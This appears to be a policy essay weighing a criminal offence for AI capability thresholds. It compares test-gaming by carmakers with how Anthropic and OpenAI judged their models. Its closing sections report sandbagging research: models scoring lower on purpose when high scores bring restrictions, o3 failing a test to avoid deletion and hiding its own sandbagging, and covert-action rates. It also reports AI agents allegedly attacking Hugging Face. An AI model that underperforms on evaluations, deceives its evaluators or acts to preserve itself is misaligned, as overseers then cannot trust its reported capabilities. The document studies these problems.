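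Larkfield could do something similar with its biology test. Suppose L4 answers 66 of 100 questions correctly with scaffolding, above the company's 60% threshold. If the team adds 12 questions that no model can answer, the score falls to 59%. Every number in the report would be true, so an offence of falsifying results might not apply unless it also covered misleading ones. A rule that fixes the questions before anyone sees a score would prevent this.

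The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its own rule differently. Under its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2013), finding coliforms several times in a month is no longer a violation in itself. Instead, a supplier with signs of contamination must investigate and correct the problem. The 5% line still helps to decide when that duty begins, so suppliers still have some reason to dilute their results, but they have less to lose by crossing it. An AI law could likewise treat a high score as the start of a duty to investigate.

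### How to prepare the test

Carmakers in Europe faced a looser test. They funded outside laboratories to run each new model on rollers through a set series of speeds. The rules did not expressly forbid carmakers from modifying the test car. Companies removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres, all of which reduce fuel use.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel consumption with their consumption in ordinary driving. They used fuel-card records from the Netherlands, where drivers enter their mileage when they fill up. A 2019 version of the paper draws on 24 million of these transactions by 266,000 drivers, mostly in company cars. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap grew to almost 55% for cars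 released in 2014.

The gap grew after the European Union announced limits on average carbon emissions in 2007. The EU calculated those emissions from the same laboratory figures, which member states also began to use to tax cars. The test had already existed for about a decade, and carmakers had used its results in their advertising, but the gap had not grown comparably. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy after the policy began was false. The gap grew substantially for all ten brands they compared.

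The study had no comparison group, because every carmaker faced the new rules at about the same time. People with company cars may drive differently from other motorists, particularly if their employer pays for the fuel. That could explain why a gap existed, but it would explain the increase only if their driving had changed. Reynaert and Sallee adjusted for the type of car, distance driven, season and other factors, and still found that the gap had grown by 34 to 46 percentage points. Gaming of the test is the most plausible explanation, although the records cannot separate the effect of taped seams from that of engines tuned to the test.

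In the same study's simulations, car buyers gained overall from the gaming, even when it fooled them, because it cost carmakers less than real compliance and so kept prices down. The extra emissions harmed other people. Larkfield's customers might likewise benefit from a flattering biology test that allowed L4 onto the market sooner, and would have little reason to complain.

Much of this preparation was lawful, which is the important fact for a legislator. The rules left the carmakers so many choices that they did not need to lie. Developers have even more choices in a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the European experience suggests that companies will use those choices once a penalty depends on the result.

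### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen went beyond preparing its cars well for tests by giving its diesel models software that detected when they were on a test bench. The software relied on signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The emission controls worked fully during tests but did much less on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

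Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without seeing the software. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, they fitted diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study generally met the limit on the road too. After the results came out in 2014, California's air regulator ran its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair, but emissions remained too high. The company admitted installing the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

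In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Two employees also pleaded guilty. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, received 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled American regulators, received seven years.

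The German cases took longer. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million in 2023 after admitting his role, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, received four and a half years in prison over the sale of more than two million cars. Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, received two years and seven months, and the other two defendants received suspended sentences. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) puts the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. These verdicts were not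 yet final, and the case against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, was on hold because of his health.

Prosecutors won these cases by proving deception. Road tests showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, and the cause was in the software. A tester might consider taping a car's seams good preparation, but it is very hard to think of an honest reason for code that detects a test and turns down the emission controls when it ends. People had to design that code, approve it and install it in millions of cars, which left records and witnesses.

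### What one pilot knew

Investigators could establish what Boeing's 737 MAX airliner did, but prosecutors could not prove what the defendant knew about it. The airliner had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. According to FlightGlobal, investigators consider the software a main cause of two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

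A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had to decide how much training pilots needed before flying Boeing's new MAX. It relied on Boeing for information about how the plane differed from the previous model, and required only a short course on a computer. Koenig reports in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* that simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane.

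Boeing originally intended MCAS to operate only outside normal flight, but in March 2016 its engineers changed the software to act in more situations. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the training material, and the final FAA report did not mention it. In 2021 the Justice Department charged him with fraud, alleging that he had learned of the change and concealed it.

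The prosecutors' best-known evidence was a message Forkner sent to a colleague in November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". This sounds like a confession, but the word "unknowingly" supports the defence, because prosecutors needed to show that he understood the change to MCAS at that point and then deliberately kept it from the FAA. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about it. Their later presentation, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (Gerger Hennessy Martin, 2022), adds that the FAA knew of the change anyway.

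In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of all four remaining charges. He was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. One juror thought the case was more about a communication failure by the company and the regulator, according to Flying's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

Boeing had already settled in January 2021, agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and the families of the dead, and admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors later accused it of breaching the agreement, but a judge dismissed the criminal case at the government's request in November 2025. No court convicted anyone of the deception. A company may settle to limit its costs and keep its contracts, so a settlement is weak evidence that prosecutors could have proved the same facts to a jury.

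The difference in proof had several causes. Volkswagen's deception was in its cars, where outside engineers could find it, while Forkner was accused of leaving something out. The people convicted in Braunschweig had run the teams that developed the engines and their electronics, whereas Forkner relied on others to tell him what the software did. In the United States, Volkswagen's guilty pleas also spared prosecutors a trial. The courts differed too, and a German panel of judges might have interpreted Forkner's message differently.

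A developer that trained its model to fail biology questions would resemble Volkswagen. Larkfield would need staff to prepare training data for that purpose, and prosecutors could look for both the staff and the data. If L4's knowledge returned after a little more training, prosecutors could also show that the test had been misleading. But a manager who is only told that L4 scored 54%, and passes the figure on, is closer to Forkner. To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove that somebody had told him about the 66%, or that he had deliberately avoided finding out.

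The comparison with Volkswagen fails if L4 learns by itself to recognise tests. A car does not acquire a defeat device by accident, so finding one is good evidence that somebody at the company intended to cheat. Sandbagging that the model initiated might look much the same to an outsider, but it would be far weaker evidence of what Larkfield's staff knew or intended.

### Repeating the measurement

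The checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and by the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Pollution changes from day to day, so a single mismatch proved little, but ordinary variation could not explain why the auditors' figures were so much lower over hundreds of readings. Everyone agreed on the unit of measurement, and a more skilled checker would not have got a reading ten times as high.

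AI is easier to check than smoke in one respect, because Larkfield can keep an exact copy of L4, while smoke disperses and can't be measured again later. If Larkfield also records its questions, tools, number of attempts and marking rules, an outsider with access to that copy can rerun the test and should get a similar score. The Gujarat trial is therefore quite good evidence that independent checks could discourage false reports of a specified test, and that it matters who chooses and pays the checkers.

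A checker's result is much weaker evidence about whether the original test was good enough. Suppose an auditor reports 54% for L4 and a checker with better scaffolding gets 66%. The higher score shows L4 can do more than the auditor found, but the auditor may have been honest and less skilled. If the checker also gets 54%, both may have missed the same ability, yet under Gujarat's bonus scheme the auditor would earn the top fee for accuracy. A scheme for AI would have to reward testers for finding abilities that others had missed, and even then nobody could be sure the search was complete.

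Outsiders also have less access to an AI model than to a car. The West Virginia researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, and the Dutch fuel records came from ordinary use. Before L4 is released, outsiders see only what Larkfield or a regulator lets them see. After release, they can test it freely, but unless Larkfield publishes the model's weights, they will usually have to test it with its safeguards on, which may hide the ability that a prosecutor wants to measure.

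Researchers who study factories and cars can also look for patterns across many results. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was a warning sign even before anyone checked a particular factory. A handful of companies release the most advanced AI models, and each uses its own tests and thresholds, so there may never be enough comparable scores for such a pattern to appear.

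## How AI developers have judged their own thresholds

The evidence about how AI developers judge their own models comes from individual decisions, many of which developers explain in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A high score could lead to extra safeguards, delay or embarrassment, but nobody risked prosecution for crossing a threshold. Since January 2026, large developers have also risked a civil fine under California's SB 53 if they break their own safety frameworks.

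### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold similar to the one in Larkfield's statute. Anthropic's threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model above it needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included filters against dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model's weights.

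Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests and gave novices better advice on producing biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for the protections, so it applied them as a precaution. When it announced the decision, Anthropic said its policy allowed "a higher standard than we are sure is needed".

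Anthropic clearly erred on the side of caution here, since such filters cost money to run and can hinder legitimate research. But it could still sell the model. About a week before the release, it had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. According to its policy's changelog, Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to bypass the filters than to steal the weights, and that few employees could steal them.

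A threshold offence would remove this middle course. If releasing a model above the threshold is a crime, extra safeguards do not make the release lawful, so a company that is unsure has to hold the model back or risk committing the offence. The words "could not rule out" would also show that managers knew of the risk, which is part of what a prosecutor must prove under a recklessness standard like the one in S. 5493.

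### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic had a harder decision about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. A model would cross the relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had automated tests with cut-off scores below which a model was clearly short of the threshold, but Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cut-offs. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. The results evidently did not follow the order of the thresholds, since Opus 4.6 just missed the pass mark on an easier test for a lower one. That test involved repairing faults in real software, and the model solved an average of 21.24 of 45 problems, against a pass mark of 22.5.

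Since most of the automated tests no longer helped, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked them whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably be enough for the model to replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic, on reflection, about what the model could do. The system card therefore gives the result as none out of 16.

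Anthropic had a reason to go back to these people because some of their answers seemed inconsistent, such as that the model could replace a researcher but probably could not manage a week-long task even with human help. But if a company questions only unwelcome answers, it will tend to end up with fewer of them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems with the survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate total was 15 out of 15, with one unknown. Staff were told at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision, and were asked to describe abilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest probability option was "unlikely", meaning anything below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

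METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this view partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic did not have that experience to draw on when it made its decision, and METR concluded that the published evidence was inadequate on its own. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi similarly agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down, and that every other developer's system was worse.

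Anthropic said its judgement that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it placed the model in a "gray zone". It also wrote the sabotage report that its policy would have required after a crossing, and judged the risk "very low but not negligible". The survey's result made little practical difference because the model already had the required security, but in a criminal case the same result could decide whether anyone went to prison.

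### Is Anthropic's research twice as fast?

Later in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a much higher one. Under the July 2026 wording, the threshold is crossed if models could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic supposes that better algorithms and more computing power together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year. At double the pace, they would bring two ninefold gains in a year, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

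In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR saw this version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

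METR published a broader assessment on the same day in November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many tests had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

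The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that this drop could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

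Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. Even the people who saw the evidence remained uncertain, because much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

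Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it shows Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two positions differ by perhaps a few per cent in a quantity that METR could only estimate to within a wide range. That difference hardly matters to a company deciding when to prepare stronger safeguards, but it could decide the verdict in a jury trial.

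### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI also took a precaution by treating its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for cybersecurity under its framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It had judged an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be below High, but expected later models to reach that level soon. Critics accused OpenAI of failing to apply the safeguards that should have followed from treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

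The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then released the model without some of the safeguards its framework required, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that this violated SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company conceded it had no definitive way to measure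 that ability and was relying on proxies.

The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, but said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

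OpenAI therefore handled doubt inconsistently. It assumed, without proof of either, that the model was highly capable at hacking and that it could not work autonomously for long periods. The first assumption led to some extra safeguards, while the second spared the company others. OpenAI may still have been right about the model's autonomy, since its tests and experts agreed.

The dispute also shows how a penalty can shift attention from a model's capabilities to the meaning of a safety framework's wording. American courts usually resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so if a statute made it a crime to break a safety framework, a developer might benefit from having written its framework unclearly.

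### Astra and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI soon faced a more serious question about "Critical", its highest cybersecurity level. A model can reach this level by, for example, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

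Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to meet the Critical definition, in which case OpenAI's framework required the company to put safeguards in place before continuing development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the text supported this. Their evidence was the models' attack on a real company, not a test score. Such an attack is stronger evidence of capability than most laboratory tasks, although it does not show how much skill was required or how well defended the target was.

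OpenAI paused work on Astra and began to rewrite its framework after finding in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) ties the changes to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. The pause and the monitoring were substantial precautions, but OpenAI took them after its models had already caused harm.

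OpenAI later released Astra, and the Midas Project made a second complaint. The group said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California went further in responding to the Hugging Face attack than to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations and endangering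 computer systems.

The suit is civil and relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires the state to prove that a model reached a capability threshold. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which is close to what a prosecutor would want to show in a recklessness case. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

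Anthropic was also using an unreleased model internally in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model appeared to be more powerful than the company's Mythos models, and that the company did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Keeping a model private limits the harm customers can do with it but would not protect the company under S. 5493, which counts internal use as deployment.

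A threshold decision applies only to the model that the developer tested. OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August do not settle whether GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level, and Anthropic's findings about its July models do not show what Claude Fable 5.2 can do. Google's Gemini 4 also needs its own judgement. A prosecutor would have to prove the capability of the version named in the charge, even if the company had replaced it by the trial.

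### Thresholds that moved

Developers have revised their thresholds as well as their models. The table shows some of the main changes since the start of 2025.

| Date | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | One threshold for AI research | Two: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Mass manipulation and disinformation treated as a possible critical risk | No longer treated as one |
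| By February 2026 | Anthropic | Virology test signals concern below 25% critical failures | Below 10% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large research teams |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | AI that can "significantly help" make novel weapons | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear whether AI's contribution counts if overall progress is not speeding up | It does not count |

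*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed a whole category of risk from its framework. Most of Anthropic's changes made its thresholds harder to cross. In its virology test, for example, people with doctoral-level expertise had to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and assessors looked for 18 possible critical failures. Fewer failures meant that the model was more helpful. Previously, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important warning sign, but now the average has to be below 1.8. Anthropic explained that the stricter figure better reflects the obstacles people meet when carrying out such instructions in a laboratory.

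People who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model would have been on the safe side of both the old and new thresholds. But if users of a later model averaged three, that model would cross the old threshold and not the new one. The trial also allowed only a rough comparison between models. Users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged fewer failures, 5.6, but they had four days for the task, while Opus 4.6 users had three.

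Other biology results for Opus 4.6 were less reassuring. The model exceeded the cut-off scores on all six tasks in a computational biology set, which no earlier Anthropic model had done, and it beat human experts on another test. Anthropic gave more weight to the virology trial and to the opinions of more than a dozen specialists, who found the model useful for speeding up research but short of original ideas. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next weapons threshold, but admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty".

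The May 2026 change may have affected whether Anthropic's models crossed the threshold. To cross the new threshold for novel weapons, a model must enable a well-funded team to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers, though they do not meet the new threshold. A model that gives significant uplift could well have met the old threshold.

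Such changes can be defended, because "significantly help" is vague and the new wording describes the danger more precisely. Anthropic also admits that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a company that finds a flaw in its own rule should be able to fix it. But a developer that can move the threshold when a model gets close is not really bound by it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically is not.

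Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 version separates the company's own plans from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the stronger measures, because less careful developers would then set the pace of AI development. GovAI explains that the company can now report that industry-wide risk is unacceptable and still decide to proceed.

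A developer could not revise a threshold written into a criminal statute, but it could still choose its own tests and cut-off scores, as Anthropic did in virology, unless the statute fixed those too.

### Weak testing, documented and suspected

Anthropic itself found the best-documented under-elicitation in these cases, with Opus 4.6. Using the company's standard scaffolding, the model achieved less than half of the 427-fold speedup it reached with experimental scaffolding. Anthropic published both results and used the higher one in its assessment, and there is no sign that it deliberately chose a weak standard setup. Several staff also thought better scaffolding might bring the model close to the threshold, so the company could not be sure that 427-fold was the limit.

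In other respects, Anthropic tried hard to avoid underestimating the model. It tested several versions from different stages of training, including some without the usual safeguards, and generally took the highest score. A separate internal team criticised the findings before the chief executive and another senior official made the decision. However, Anthropic was short of time and used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its results, but found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had done so.

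The objections to the staff survey show that its method could have hidden a worrying answer, but not that anyone intended it to. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure on the staff. For GPT-5.3-Codex, critics disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its rules and its confidence in its autonomy tests, but they did not show that the company had concealed a higher score.

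Outside reviewers can reduce these doubts only as far as the developer lets them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to examine the model's reasoning and judged that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. Such answers are useful if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could give the same ones. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey, but it did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR published its criticisms in full.

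### What the lawyers would read

Much of the evidence against these decisions comes from the developers. Anthropic published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in its survey, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of autonomy. If such disclosures could help convict someone, a company's lawyers would try to keep them out of the next system card. The lawyers might also commission the tests themselves, because American law often protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, though not the underlying facts. The public would then know less, even if the testing were just as good.

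The threat of prison could also make developers more careful. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 when only its reputation and its own policy were at stake, and a manager who faced prison might have delayed the release until the tests were clearer. The cases cannot show which effect would be larger. They come from two companies that published detailed frameworks before any law required them to, and a more secretive developer might react differently.

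OpenAI faced possible civil penalties under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. It defended its reading of its own framework but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The maximum fine is trivial for a company of that size, so the episode is weak evidence of how its managers would behave if they might go to prison.

Anthropic's filing to go public is a better guide in one respect, because a wilfully false statement in such a document is a federal crime. In the filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold. This was franker than its public statement in August, although its research may also have accelerated in the meantime. Frankness protects the company when the crime is misleading investors, but under a threshold offence the same warning could become evidence against it.

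## Whether models underperform when a high score has consequences

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly attributed their doubts about their own models to weak tests and unclear thresholds. But even a good test gives a misleading result if the model scores lower than it could. One claim is that models can do this on purpose. A second is that they do it when a prompt or test scenario encourages it. A third, much stronger claim is that a model has done it unprompted in a test that decided whether its developer could release it. Only the third, if true, would mean that an honest developer has already released a model because of a sandbagged result.

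### The experiments of 2024

Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, told leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. The models did so while maintaining their performance on harmless general questions. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities, and these models then underperformed on a well-known set of questions about hazardous knowledge that was not used in the training. Some models could also aim for a chosen score. Getting a model to copy a weaker model's answers was harder and worked only moderately well.

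These results are more informative about developers than about models. Larkfield could probably make L4 score 54% on dangerous biology while keeping it excellent at ordinary laboratory work, but making the mistakes look natural would be harder. A model that fails easy questions and answers hard ones correctly might arouse suspicion, whatever its total score.

Later in 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave six models the goal of advancing mathematics and set them an arithmetic test. The models read that their developer would not deploy them if they got more than half the answers right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 34%, from 99% when a high score carried no penalty. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82% to 62%, and Claude 3 Opus from 35% to 20%. The other three showed no clear difference. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning, the text it produces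 while working towards an answer, that it needed to underperform.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall in score would usually have kept the model in use. On average, o1 stayed above the 50% line, and Claude 3 Opus had no reason to score lower because it was already below the line. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's summary of its work, describes the models in this study as "strongly nudged" to pursue a goal. However, Apollo also saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperform when the prompt gave it no goal, apparently because training had given it a tendency to be helpful, and it could only be helpful if it was deployed.

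### Is it sandbagging if the prompt suggests it?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, think AI researchers risk a similar mistake. Van der Weij and colleagues compared models told to underperform with models told to answer correctly. The difference in scores could simply mean that models follow instructions, which is neither surprising nor very alarming.

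The objection applies less directly to Apollo's arithmetic test, because nobody told those models to fail. But many studies give a model one goal and then show it information that points towards another. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same thing with a harmless subject. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver after reading that another is better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The researchers suspect that some alarming results owe more to the story around the test than to the model's behaviour.

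Researchers who run such experiments accept that many of them need better controls, but say the need depends on an experiment's purpose. One sufficiently sophisticated example may be enough to show that a model can deceive, and one example can refute a developer's claim that its model never does. Controls become essential for estimating how likely a model is to deceive people in practice, since a prompt can produce almost any behaviour. These researchers also defend talk of a model's beliefs and aims as the clearest way to describe what models do. Summerfield and colleagues think such talk often goes beyond the evidence. The choice of words matters little for a threshold offence, because the model is not the defendant.

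Summerfield and colleagues also consider the reply that the ability to scheme is dangerous even in a model that only schemes on request. They agree that it creates some risk, but a smaller one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring if Larkfield wants an accurate score, since it can tell L4 to do its best, but Larkfield could also tell L4 to underperform if it wanted a low score.

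Larkfield could separate strategy from obedience by changing only the stated consequence of a high score. It could give L4 its biology questions once with a note that high scorers will face restrictions, and again with a note that they will get a new name. If L4 scored 54% with the first note and 66% with the second, the threat of restrictions would explain the difference. If both notes lowered the score equally, L4 would probably be reacting to any mention of high scores.

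The pattern of wrong answers can also help detect deliberate underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to detect patients who feign memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right. Someone who gets only five right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25%, the same as one that knows nothing, so its answers don't show that it knew the right ones even when it has been told to underperform. Larger models may behave differently.

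### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI and Apollo Research later tested models without telling them to hide anything. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they put models in situations where concealment would be useful, such as simulated office work in which a rule got in the way of a task. They mainly tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, using more than 180 simulations.

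The result closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation came from a chemistry test. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, o3 found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. o3 did more than follow an instruction, because its training must have given it some reason to avoid deletion. But the researchers had written the note, and one episode does not show how often o3 would do the same.

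In another test, o3 had to judge a record of its own sandbagging after reading that its developer would not deploy it if the sandbagging were discovered. The prompt again included a consequence but no goal. Apollo Research reports that o3 sometimes answered honestly only because it had correctly inferred that the situation was a test. In rare cases, o3 accepted in its reasoning the developers' assurance that they could not read that reasoning, and then deliberately classified the record as showing no sandbagging.

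OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that o3 took covert actions 13% of the time across all the tests. It defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, so the figure includes lying and sabotage and is not a rate of sandbagging. After the researchers trained the models to reason about a set of rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

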